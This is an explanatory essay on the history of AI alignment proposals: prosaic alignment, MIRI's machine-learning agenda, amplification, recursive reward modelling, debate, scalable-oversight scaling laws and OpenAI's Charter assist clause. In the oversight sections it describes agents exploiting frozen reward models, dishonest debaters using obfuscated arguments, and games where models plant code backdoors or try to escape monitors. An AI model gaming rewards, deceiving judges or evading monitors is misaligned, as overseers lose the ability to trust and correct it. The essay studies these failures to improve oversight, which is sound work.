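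Christiano had two replies to the claim that prosaic alignment was infeasible. The first was that nobody should be confident of it, because showing that a problem can't be solved requires ruling out every possible solution, and the arguments against prosaic alignment were nowhere near that rigorous. He compared the claim to saying that a computer system can't be compromised. The comparison also works against optimists, because someone who claims to have aligned a superhuman system has to rule out every way it might go wrong, including ways that people would not think of.

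His second reply was that work on prosaic alignment would be valuable even if the problem turned out to be insoluble. Developers would then know that they couldn't quickly catch up on alignment after building AGI, and that avoiding catastrophe would require coordination between them. Strong evidence that the problem was insoluble might also persuade AI researchers to look for a different approach to building AI. Christiano thought they probably wouldn't seriously pursue one without such evidence.

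The second reply is persuasive if research leads either to a solution or to a clear demonstration that there isn't one. Wei Dai, who was more pessimistic than both Christiano and MIRI, doubted it would do either. He thought efficient aligned AI was almost certainly possible in principle, so researchers were unlikely to find a fundamental obstacle to building it. He expected aligned systems to take much longer to develop than unaligned ones, for many messy reasons. In that case, years of work might produce neither a usable method nor a warning strong enough to change anyone's plans.

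A later criticism of Christiano's own method, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, objects that its author could see no concrete setup in which all the parts of the scheme worked together. This puts the burden on the proposer to describe a working method, so the critic did not need to prove that one was impossible. The question was still open in November 2021, when evhub (2021) made the optimistic case in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* and Yudkowsky joined the discussion beneath it.

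### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

In May 2016, six months before Christiano's essay, MIRI (2016) announced that half of its research team would spend most of their time on a new machine-learning agenda for at least a year. In its general research programme, MIRI took no position on whether advanced AI would resemble present machine learning. But recent progress suggested that fairly simple neural-network methods could be powerful and general, so under the new agenda MIRI would study what would follow if similar techniques produced AGI.

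*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, set out eight research topics. The examples below come from the paper and MIRI's announcement.

| Topic | What researchers would try to build |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | A classifier that has seen Soviet tanks only in sunshine and American tanks only under cloud, and asks for help with a Soviet tank under cloud |
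| Robust human imitation | A system that imitates a person doing a complex task, including the aspects that are hard to check |
| Informed oversight | A story-writing system that also reports whether it has plagiarised |
| Generalizable environmental goals | A system that puts a real strawberry in the room instead of fooling its own sensors |
| Conservative concepts | A system that learns from 100 burritos and makes an ordinary one, not a tiny one that costs less |
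| Impact measures | A system that builds a house without demolishing the neighbours' houses for materials |
| Mild optimization | A system that stops once it has achieved its goal fairly well |
| Averting instrumental incentives | A system with no incentive to prevent its own shutdown |

Several topics overlap with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and conversations with Christiano inspired some of them. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes the first three as ways of trading some autonomy for safety, while the other five are meant to make systems more reliable when people can't oversee them.

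Taylor and colleagues set a higher standard for solutions than most machine-learning research does. A solution had to work for systems much more capable than any that existed, so it could not depend on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. They wanted guarantees, such as that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. Being right 95% of the time was not enough, because a single mistake could be catastrophic.

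MIRI thus accepted the resemblance assumption for the sake of research but did not rely on continuity. A method that met this standard would still work if the next system were far more capable than the last. MIRI also did not accept that ordinary methods would be enough. One of its staff later explained that the agenda allowed for AGI descended from current techniques but assumed that aligning it would take deep new insights into intelligence. A comment from MIRI's side in *MIRI update and fundraising case* calls the scenario relatively pessimistic because it left little time before AGI and involved technology not much more principled than deep learning.

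Jessica Taylor, who led the agenda, wrote in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* that progress had been slow and that her own work on ambiguity identification looked like a dead end. She had chosen the problems because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but she had no strong sense of how anyone would solve them. For several, it was unclear what a solution would look like mathematically, which made them a poor fit for her preference for theory. She also acknowledged that she had spent most of her time as leader on other things.

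MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) confirmed that the institute had reduced its work on the agenda because the problems seemed less tractable than others it was working on. An outside assessment, *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, found that most of MIRI's published work had stayed close to its older theoretical programme anyway. Yet MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that its senior staff now thought AGI was more likely to arrive early than they had previously thought, which was half of the scenario the agenda had been written for. By 2018, Soares was describing a search for new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent by design and serve as an alternative to gradient descent. He did not expect them to compete with ordinary machine learning soon.

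The failure is some evidence for MIRI's view that the problems are hard, and Taylor came to think that several were difficult philosophically as well as mathematically. It is weaker evidence about whether prosaic alignment is feasible, because a few theorists worked on the agenda part-time, without the kind of experiments that later became common at the labs.

### Resemblance by 2026

Christiano's general picture has held up well. The leading AI systems of 2026 are still neural networks trained by gradient descent on very large amounts of data, without a theory of how the resulting intelligence works. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, appeared in 2017, but it seems to be one of the architectural details that Christiano expected to be missing rather than a new idea about the nature of intelligence.

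Christiano was less accurate about training. He expected reinforcement learning to produce superhuman prosaic AGI, because he thought other approaches would need new ideas to exceed human performance. Language models instead acquired most of their general abilities by learning to predict human-written text. Developers then used reinforcement learning to make them more helpful, and from 2024 they used much more of it on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This later shift fits his reasoning better than the training of the first generation of chatbots did.

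A model that has learned from human writing can often follow a request in ordinary language, which Christiano's profit-maximising company could not be relied on to do. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that it is easy to get helpful and honest behaviour from current language models because they learn by imitation. It predicts that future AI will instead get its behaviour from reinforcement learning and treat people as a resource to manipulate. If so, safety methods that work on today's models could fail on their successors, even though both are neural networks.

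Some researchers expect an intermediate path. *My research agenda and work* tries to predict the first transformative AI in detail, and its main candidate is language models with added human-like cognitive abilities. It uses "prosaic alignment" to mean the empirical study of current systems. Christiano's original meaning also included theoretical work, and he thought some approaches needed good ideas before anyone would know which experiments to run.

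Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research when Christiano and MIRI began this debate, denies that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. But the alternative he has long favoured, in which networks learn from video and other sensory data to predict how the world changes, is also a form of deep learning. If he is right, much of the safety research specific to language models may lose its value, but work on problems common to trained neural networks could still apply.

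The success of deep learning since 2016 makes Christiano's figure of 10% look very cautious. It does not settle his dispute with MIRI, because Soares also thought that people could reach AGI with such methods and doubted only that they could align it.

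## Iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling

In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three methods for training AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge. Amodei and colleagues had named this problem scalable oversight. In iterated amplification, copies of a model help a person answer harder questions, and the next model learns from the answers. In recursive reward modelling, trained models help a person grade their successors. In debate, two models criticise each other's answers in front of a human judge. Christiano co-wrote the papers on amplification and debate, and his answer to the claim that nobody could align prosaic AGI relied largely on amplification.

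### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described a training loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. A person takes a question and splits it into smaller questions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. A new model learns to give that answer directly, without the person or the copies.
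5. The new model replaces the old one, and the cycle starts again with harder questions.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a person with access to a model M answers a question. In iterated amplification, developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M).

For example, suppose a machine shuffles eight cards in the same way every time. It moves the card in position 1 to position 4, the card in 4 to 7, the card in 7 to 2 and the card in 2 to 8. A person wants to know where the card in position 1 will be after four shuffles. They can look up single moves, and can ask only two questions before answering.

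In the first round the model is untrained, so the person answers two-shuffle questions without its help. Two look-ups show that the card in position 1 goes to 4 and then to 7. After training on enough of these examples, the model can answer any two-shuffle question. In the second round, the person asks one copy of the model where the card in position 1 goes after two shuffles, and it answers 7. The person asks another copy where a card in position 7 goes after two shuffles, and it answers 8. The person therefore answers 8 to the four-shuffle question, and the next model learns to answer such questions directly. A sixth round would reach 64 shuffles, although the person only ever combines two answers.

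Christiano and his co-authors hoped to use the method on questions such as which of two public transport systems a city should build. The person might ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks, then decide how much each should count. The model would learn these value judgements along with the facts.

The game-playing program AlphaZero improved through a similar loop, but the rules of the game determined who had won. Amplification has no outside measure of success, so the only standard for a good answer is the way the person splits questions and combines answers. The method works only if a person with several copies of a model does better than one copy alone, though Christiano and colleagues thought it would be enough for ten copies to perform 10% better than one. They pointed out that human organisations often outperform individuals, and that copies of a model would have no office politics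 or conflicting preferences. This comparison assumes that each copy is trying to solve the problem it has been given, which the method has to preserve from one round to the next.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out DeepMind's version, in which the person grades work instead of demonstrating it. In ordinary reward modelling, as in RLHF, a reward model learns from people's feedback, though the feedback need not be comparisons. In the recursive version, developers first train an agent on tasks that people can judge unaided. That agent then helps a person judge the next agent's work, and the next agent helps with the one after it.

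One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every piece of feedback would take too long, so a helper summarises the plot, checks the spelling, describes how the characters develop and assesses the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and developers can train the helper on them by ordinary reward modelling.

Leike and his co-authors listed two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough. They argued that most people learn each other's intentions, and that machine learning had already captured other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The second is that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Peer reviewers can assess research they could not have done themselves, and most computer scientists believe that some problems are much harder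 to solve than to check. The second assumption fails for a bare yes-or-no answer, which may be as hard to judge as to find, but Leike and his co-authors thought it would hold if the agent also had to explain its answer.

The method also requires that each helper's job be simpler and narrower than the job of the agent it helps to judge, and that the helpers together cover everything that matters. If they checked a novel's plot, spelling and prose but not its originality, the agent could score well by copying someone else's book.

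Neither of the listed assumptions concerns the pace of AI progress. Leike and colleagues also thought that most of the method could work with other scalable learning methods in place of deep neural networks, which reduces its dependence on the resemblance assumption. They warned readers not to treat the method as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

### How close the supervisor has to be

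Amplification and recursive reward modelling both need each supervisor to be nearly as able as the model it trains. In amplification, a person working with copies of the model stays "modestly smarter" than the model alone, which is repeatedly trained to match them. In recursive reward modelling, if a person and their helper can't follow the new agent's work, they will reward work that merely looks good.

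This condition applies to the sequence of models a developer trains and doesn't require AI in general to progress gradually. A comment in the discussion of *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, apparently by Christiano, makes the difference clear by arguing that before developers have an extremely intelligent AI, they will have "or could choose to train" a slightly less intelligent one, which they can use to guide the training of the next. Even without amplification, the supervisor would then be only a little less able than the system in training.

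If a lab's next model will use 64 times as much computation as its last, the lab could train five models in between, each using twice as much as the one before. If the last model used 1 unit of computation, these five would use 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 units, nearly doubling the computation needed to reach the next model. Fourfold steps would need only two extra models, which would use 20 units. The lab might also save copies of the large model partway through its training, which would cost very little. A developer can therefore build a gradual series of models even if the outside world sees one sudden leap. Conversely, gradual progress across the industry does not help a lab that skips the models in between.

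Developers have this control only if capability rises smoothly with inputs, the first of the three meanings of continuity. If a model gains a dangerous ability all at once at some threshold, developers cannot train a supervisor that has half of it. Pan and colleagues' traffic controllers changed their behaviour abruptly at a certain network size, though only in a narrow simulation. A supervisor close to the model in general ability may also be a poor judge of a particular kind of work. OpenAI's 2022 plan to automate alignment research raised the same difficulty, since people would have to judge the research.

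### Faults that build up

If each round preserves 99% of what people wanted from the previous system, and nothing lost is recovered, about 82% is left after 20 rounds and about 37% after 100. To keep 95% after 100 rounds, each round would have to preserve about 99.95%.

Correction changes these numbers a great deal. If a check after each round repaired half of the new faults, about 61% would survive 100 rounds, and if it repaired nine-tenths of them, about 90% would. A single percentage is a crude measure because it treats all faults alike. A model that gets slightly worse at reporting its mistakes is more worrying than one that gets slightly worse at arithmetic, because its later faults will be harder to repair.

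Leike and colleagues called it an important open question whether errors would accumulate or training could dampen them. They suggested using several agents at once, or training agents to look for mistakes. If developers could keep the errors within bounds, they could argue for safety by something like mathematical induction, in which the first agent is aligned and every aligned agent helps produce an aligned successor.

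Earlier experiments on Atari games showed why the checks have to continue. When researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it, the agent learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Its score from the reward model rose while its score in the game collapsed. People who keep giving feedback during training can correct the reward model, but only while they can still recognise such exploits. Error correction therefore also depends on a supervisor that is close enough to the model in capability.

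### Splitting problems in practice

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic tasks. They replaced the person with a program that correctly split each question into subquestions, and counted how many times they had to call the program during training.

| Task | Consultations |
|---|---|
| Follow an item through many repetitions of the same shuffle | 7,000 |
| Work out a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
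| Find the label shared by a connected group of items | 20,000 |
| Find the shortest route through a network | 24,000 |
| Add up a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

The models learned almost as quickly as others that trained directly on the right answers, though amplification used about twice as much computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, which would be far too many for a human expert to supply. In the shuffling task, a person with the model's help was slightly less accurate at each new level of difficulty than the model had been at the level below, because one answer now required several correct smaller ones. (Here too a program stood in for the person.)

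These results show that the loop can be stable without an outside measure of success. The researchers acknowledged that the results are not evidence that people can break down interesting problems. The program never split a problem badly, and every basic fact it looked up was correct, so the experiments excluded two of the most likely sources of error.

Three years later, OpenAI tried a task closer to ordinary work. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A fixed procedure cut each book into sections. The model summarised the sections, then repeatedly summarised groups of summaries until one summary covered the book. At each level, human labelers wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, working from the same text or summaries as the model. Feedback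 from people who had to read each book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

For the final test, the team took the 40 most popular books of 2020 according to Goodreads, none of which the model had seen in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but the model's were much worse on average and often read like lists of events.

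Whole-book summaries scored well below the summaries at any single level because they accumulated mistakes from every level. Extra training on the lowest level generally improved the summaries one level up. Training on the whole tree was less successful. Training only on the first part of each book worked about as well, and the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

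Some mistakes came from the splitting itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance, but a model that saw only that passage reported a marriage proposal. Chapter summaries may also leave out a detail in a mystery novel that seems trivial until the last chapter, or the small moments through which resentment slowly builds. A supervisor as able as the model would miss these things too if it saw only the same pieces. Small steps between models are therefore not enough, because the task must also be one that can be split without losing necessary context.

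The tree did help people check the result, because a reader could often trace a suspicious claim down through the lower summaries to the original text. Wu and colleagues regarded the method as a form of amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. They did not train a model to summarize a whole book directly, so they left out the step in which a new model learns to do the work of the whole team.

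### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models through a competitive game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most useful true information. The method rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The agents follow only the line of argument that each thinks will win, so the judge doesn't have to compare beaches, temperatures and every other consideration.

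Counting prime numbers shows how much work debate can save the judge. Alice claims to know how many primes there are among roughly the first million numbers, and gives a separate count for each half. The two counts must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and whether that number is prime.

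Irving and his co-authors stated the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge limited to checks that run in polynomial time (no faster-growing than some fixed power of the question's length) can settle problems in the class NP by inspecting one proposed solution. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, an apparently much larger class that contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The result assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, and Irving and his co-authors offered it as an analogy for human judges.

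One experiment tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that could see only four or six bright pixels of an image. Two debaters, who could see the whole image, took turns revealing those pixels, one arguing for the right label and the other for a wrong one. In one version, the lying debater had to choose a false label at the start. In the other, the liar won if the judge made any mistake.

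| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar not committed to a label | Debate, liar committed to a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The largest gains are partly due to an easier decision. When both debaters committed to a label, the judge chose between two labels instead of ten, although the liar could use whichever of the nine false labels worked best. The smaller gains in the other version are a fairer comparison. The debaters were search programs that could test each move on the judge, so the experiment did not show that trained agents would learn to be honest. They could see more than the judge, but a superhuman AI would also reason better than its judge. They also could not lie about a pixel's colour, whereas a debater using ordinary language can make things up.

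Debate is less vulnerable to a jump in capability than methods in which each model helps supervise a more capable one. If the model suddenly improves, both debaters improve together, so they remain evenly matched. The judge can be much weaker than either debater, provided lies remain easier to refute than to tell. But debate depends on how well people judge, and its inventors worried that judges might simply prefer the answer they already believed.

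OpenAI tested debate between people in 2020, mostly on physics questions with counterintuitive answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that Beth Barnes and Christiano found a problem with "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater could build a long, complicated argument that an honest opponent had no short way to rebut. Unlike Bob in the prime-counting example, who always knows which half is wrong, the honest debater may be unable to point to one clear mistake.

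Later studies of debate on reading comprehension questions had conflicting results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, while *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that it did on questions from the same collection. The second team attributed the difference to longer debates, judges who could ask questions, and a larger gap between judges and debaters, since its judges could not read the story at all. A judge who knows less has more to gain from a debate. The 2023 result is encouraging for supervision across a gap in knowledge, but it doesn't show whether debate helps across a gap in reasoning ability.

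### Yudkowsky's challenge to amplification

Yudkowsky criticised Christiano's approach in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* in March 2018, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky's first objection was that a system of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. Christiano had described people who each worked for a single day and passed messages to one another, none of whom saw the whole task. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters he doesn't understand. If nobody in the bureaucracy understands what it is doing, its members' good intentions can't guide it.

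He asked how people who started out knowing only arithmetic, but could learn algebra in a day, could together invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks. He thought they could do it only by operating the parts of a general intelligence that they didn't understand.

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He hoped to build weak agents that weren't pursuing harmful goals, combine them in a way that made them more capable without creating such goals, and repeat. He thought the dispute was about whether people can divide intellectual work into small pieces, and wanted to settle it by experiment. The book summaries later gave some support to both men, since the method produced plausible summaries of very long books but lost meaning that depended on the whole book.

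A commenter suggested that the answer might depend on how long each person has to think. Scientists with a week each could spend a day or two learning what the others had found, and then add to it. With only ten minutes each, nobody could hold the necessary knowledge. They would become "human transistors" in a larger machine, and nobody would know whether that machine was safe. Christiano replied that different people in a group could also represent different parts of a theory.

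Yudkowsky's second objection was that imitating someone perfectly can be harder than outperforming them, just as it's harder to build a program that plays Go exactly like a particular master than one that beats him. He thought a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy too, and considered this a new way to avoid the usual dangers of reinforcement learning. But a system able to imitate people that well would already be dangerous, and a less exact imitation might not be trustworthy. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, and wanted imperfect imitations that could make plenty of mistakes without pursuing harmful goals.

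This left the problem of detecting hidden faults. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. The example also counts against DeepMind's assumption that judging is easier than doing, because confirming one wanted result doesn't rule out every unwanted one. Christiano proposed a smarter overseer with access to the weaker agent's internal reasoning. He expected to get that overseer through amplification, so his proposal depended on amplification working up to that point. He also needed techniques to make the model reliable in rare situations, and said that proof that either the oversight or the reliability was impossible would largely convince him that he was "doomed".

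Speed was a further constraint. Christiano had become pessimistic about a scheme that used a million predictors to check one another, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly ruin a project. Developers who add models to the ladder to keep each supervisor close to the model it supervises must therefore avoid slowing the project much. Christiano didn't claim to have solved the problem. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's proposal would fail as it stood, but still recommended funding his work generously.

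### Measuring the gap

The papers of 2018 did not say how close a supervisor had to be. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with language models in four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. They used Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. If the overseer has rating G at a game and the opponent has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

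p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer 400 points behind at the game itself would therefore win one time in eleven. Engels and his co-authors estimated how skill on each side of each game rose with a model's general rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points above the first overseer in general rating. They allowed intermediate models, each overseeing the next, and chose the number of steps that gave the best result.

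| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success fell further with larger gaps. Better models were much better at judging debates but no better at misleading the judge. In the code game, attackers gained more from general ability than auditors did, but the stronger attackers mostly wrote more backdoors that worked and did not hide them any better.

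These estimates come from simplified games in which the opponents behaved badly only because the researchers had told them to. Engels and colleagues played each game as a single step, then multiplied the chances of success as if the steps were independent. In a real sequence of training steps, one bad supervisor could make the next worse, or a later check could catch the mistake.

Their model can also be used to calculate when smaller steps help. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage at the game over an opponent of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill on either side. The target is 400 points above the first overseer, and every step has to succeed.

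| Steps | General gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 40 | 89% | 31% |

Two steps carry less risk than one, but ten carry much more, because even an overseer as able as its opponent would fail one time in eleven. Past a certain point, each extra step therefore adds more risk than narrowing the gap removes. Even a developer who can make the steps arbitrarily small needs overseers that almost never fail against an equally able opponent, or a way to catch their failures later.

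## The OpenAI Charter's promise to assist a rival

Training a series of intermediate models and checking each one takes time, and a developer who fears losing a race may skip this work. In April 2018, OpenAI promised in its Charter that, under certain conditions, it would stop competing with another AI project and start assisting it. To keep this promise (the assist clause), OpenAI would have to recognize in advance that AGI was approaching, which its founders had not always expected anyone to do.

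### What the founders expected

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote about takeoff in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015), before the company existed. He called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", or be so gradual that people would barely notice it. Because nobody understood how human intelligence works, he wrote, researchers could be on the wrong track entirely or "one algorithm away" from matching it.

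In the second part, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*, Altman asked governments to regulate the field. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and self-improving software would need human intervention before each new round of improvement. Altman expected a great deal to depend on the first superhuman system, so he wanted its rules to make it detect any others in development but take no action against them. He thanked Dario Amodei in particular for reading drafts.

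Altman's 2015 emails to Elon Musk, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, were more competitive. In May he told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he wrote that the mission of their proposed organisation would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals.

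When OpenAI launched that December, its founders promised to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible. In an interview quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, Altman argued that many AIs could restrain the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else". This assumes that no system gets far ahead of the rest. The essay, first published on the blog Slate Star Codex as *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), responds to OpenAI's plan with a parable about a cheap nuclear bomb that destroys a hemisphere if its builder makes a mistake. In the parable, the world's elites send instructions to every household so that no country can monopolise the bomb, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

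On 2 January 2016 a critic of OpenAI's openness sent Musk a link to that essay, and Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied within the hour. He said the essay was concerned with a "hard takeoff", meaning a jump in capability too fast for anyone to respond to. If safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, publishing everything would let an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open "as we get closer to building AI", but he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being. He did not say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was.

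Sutskever's plan required OpenAI to notice when AI was getting close. That would be most difficult in a hard takeoff, because there may be no sign of one until it starts. The assist clause that OpenAI later wrote has the same difficulty.

By July 2017 Sutskever had a more specific forecast, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. He expected hardware for deep learning to become ten times faster each year for four or five years. In as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use so much computation that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He thought researchers would find that algorithm within another two to four years. His forecast combined smooth growth in inputs with a sudden result. He wrote that OpenAI needed the best results every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage" to be in the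 business of building safe AGI.

Nine months later, OpenAI promised in its Charter that it might help another group build AGI first. It said it had refined the Charter's strategy over two years, with comments from people inside and outside the company. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which came to trial in 2026, produced some evidence about the founders' motives. KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the co-founders had felt no single person should control AGI. Musk had wanted control of a planned for-profit company, and he left the board in February 2018. People who object to one person owning AGI may be more willing to let another group build it. But the testimony was about control of OpenAI, and it does not explain why the company chose this promise.

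### What OpenAI promised

The promise in OpenAI's Charter follows from a worry that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The promise has several parts, and each leaves something unspecified.

| Part | The Charter's words | What OpenAI left open |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" | Whose values count, and who assesses the project |
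| How close it must be | It "comes close to building AGI before we do" | How to compare two projects that both keep secrets |
| Suggested trigger | "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" | Whose forecast counts, and whether the rival has to succeed first |
| What OpenAI does | "stop competing with and start assisting" | Whether it would lend staff, computers or research, and whether it would stop selling products |
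| Terms | "case-by-case agreements" | What happens if the rival refuses |

The promise could reduce the danger before OpenAI had to keep it. Suppose a rival is a few months ahead and wants to spend six months testing its system. It may skip the tests if it expects OpenAI to overtake it in the meantime, so trusting OpenAI to stop competing and help would give it time to run them. But the rival has to know in advance that it qualifies for help, and the Charter contains no procedure for finding out.

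In February 2016 Musk told his fellow OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The assist clause would not apply if OpenAI judged the leading project to be unsafe. OpenAI would presumably race harder in that situation, which is when a race is most dangerous.

The Charter also doesn't require OpenAI to slow down when it is ahead. A separate principle requires the company to stay "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because OpenAI thought that advocating safety would not be enough alone. Success at this makes any rival less likely to qualify for OpenAI's help.

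Although it was part of a campaign against OpenAI's plans to restructure, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* describes the Charter as placing the company's charitable purpose above competitive and financial goals. The Charter's text supports that reading, since OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that benefits everyone. In 2015, by contrast, Altman had wanted to build the first AGI.

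### What the promise takes for granted

To keep its promise, OpenAI would have to see how far a rival had got. Forecasters would have to agree at least roughly on the rival's chances about two years in advance. There would also have to be a recognisable point at which somebody had built AGI.

If progress is gradual, outsiders can judge a lab by the systems it has released, because its next one will be only modestly better. After a sudden jump in capability, the lab's latest public system would be a poor guide to what it had in private. Secrecy causes the same problem, and OpenAI predicted in the Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Altman's earlier proposal that companies show regulators their systems would have helped, but OpenAI did not include it in the Charter.

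Gradual progress also gives forecasters something to extrapolate from, and it tends to bring their forecasts together because each new system shows some of them that they expected too much or too little. Suppose instead that AGI requires one more idea, and that there is a 10% chance each year that somebody will find it. The chance of AGI within two years is then 1 − 0.9², or 19%. It will still be 19% the day before somebody has the idea, so the suggested trigger never applies. The yearly chance would have to be about 29% for the two-year chance to reach 50%.

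Sutskever's 2017 forecast is a partial exception. He thought AGI might appear overnight, but that hardware trends would show roughly when this could happen. A forecaster who follows those trends might therefore give two years' warning of a sudden event. This works best if computation is the main thing missing, but Sutskever thought several key ideas were missing as well.

The remaining condition, a recognisable finish line, is harder to satisfy when progress is more gradual. Suppose AI systems currently outperform people at 20% of economically valuable work and gain ten percentage points a year. They will pass 50%, the threshold implied by the Charter's definition of AGI, in three years, so the two-year window will open in one year. Another assessor also counts work that AI does better only with some human help, and puts today's share at 35%. At the same rate of progress, AGI is then eighteen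 months away, and the window opened six months ago.

The Charter's requirement that the systems be "highly autonomous" supports the first assessor's view, but it doesn't specify how much help is too much. The world would also look much the same in the month when the share rose from 49% to 51%. OpenAI nevertheless treated AGI as something that one project could build before another.

These conditions can all hold at once if progress is steady. But gradual progress may also keep several labs close together, so that no project is clearly the one to assist. A sudden jump could produce a clear leader, but without the two years' notice.

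### Working out the trigger

A rival may fall well short of the suggested trigger even when AGI is likely to arrive soon. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within two years, and the rival has a 50% chance of being first if it does. The rival's chance of building the first AGI within two years is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, so OpenAI would keep competing. More generally, if P is the chance that anyone builds AGI within two years and s is the rival's chance of being first if someone does, the trigger is met only when P × s is greater than 0.5.

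| Chance of AGI within two years | The rival's chance of being first must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | No chance is high enough |
| 60% | 83% |
| 70% | 71% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% |

If the chance of any project building AGI were 60%, the rival would have to be five times as likely to be first as all the other projects combined. If four labs were evenly matched, none of them would qualify even if AGI were certain.

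The word "success" could also be read more loosely, to mean only that the rival builds AGI within two years, whether or not it is first. If the rival and OpenAI each had a 55% chance of doing this, OpenAI would have to stop competing and assist a lab that was no further ahead than itself. If the rival had made the same promise, each lab would have to stop and assist the other. The words "before we do" favour the stricter reading, although they appear in the general condition, not in the suggested trigger.

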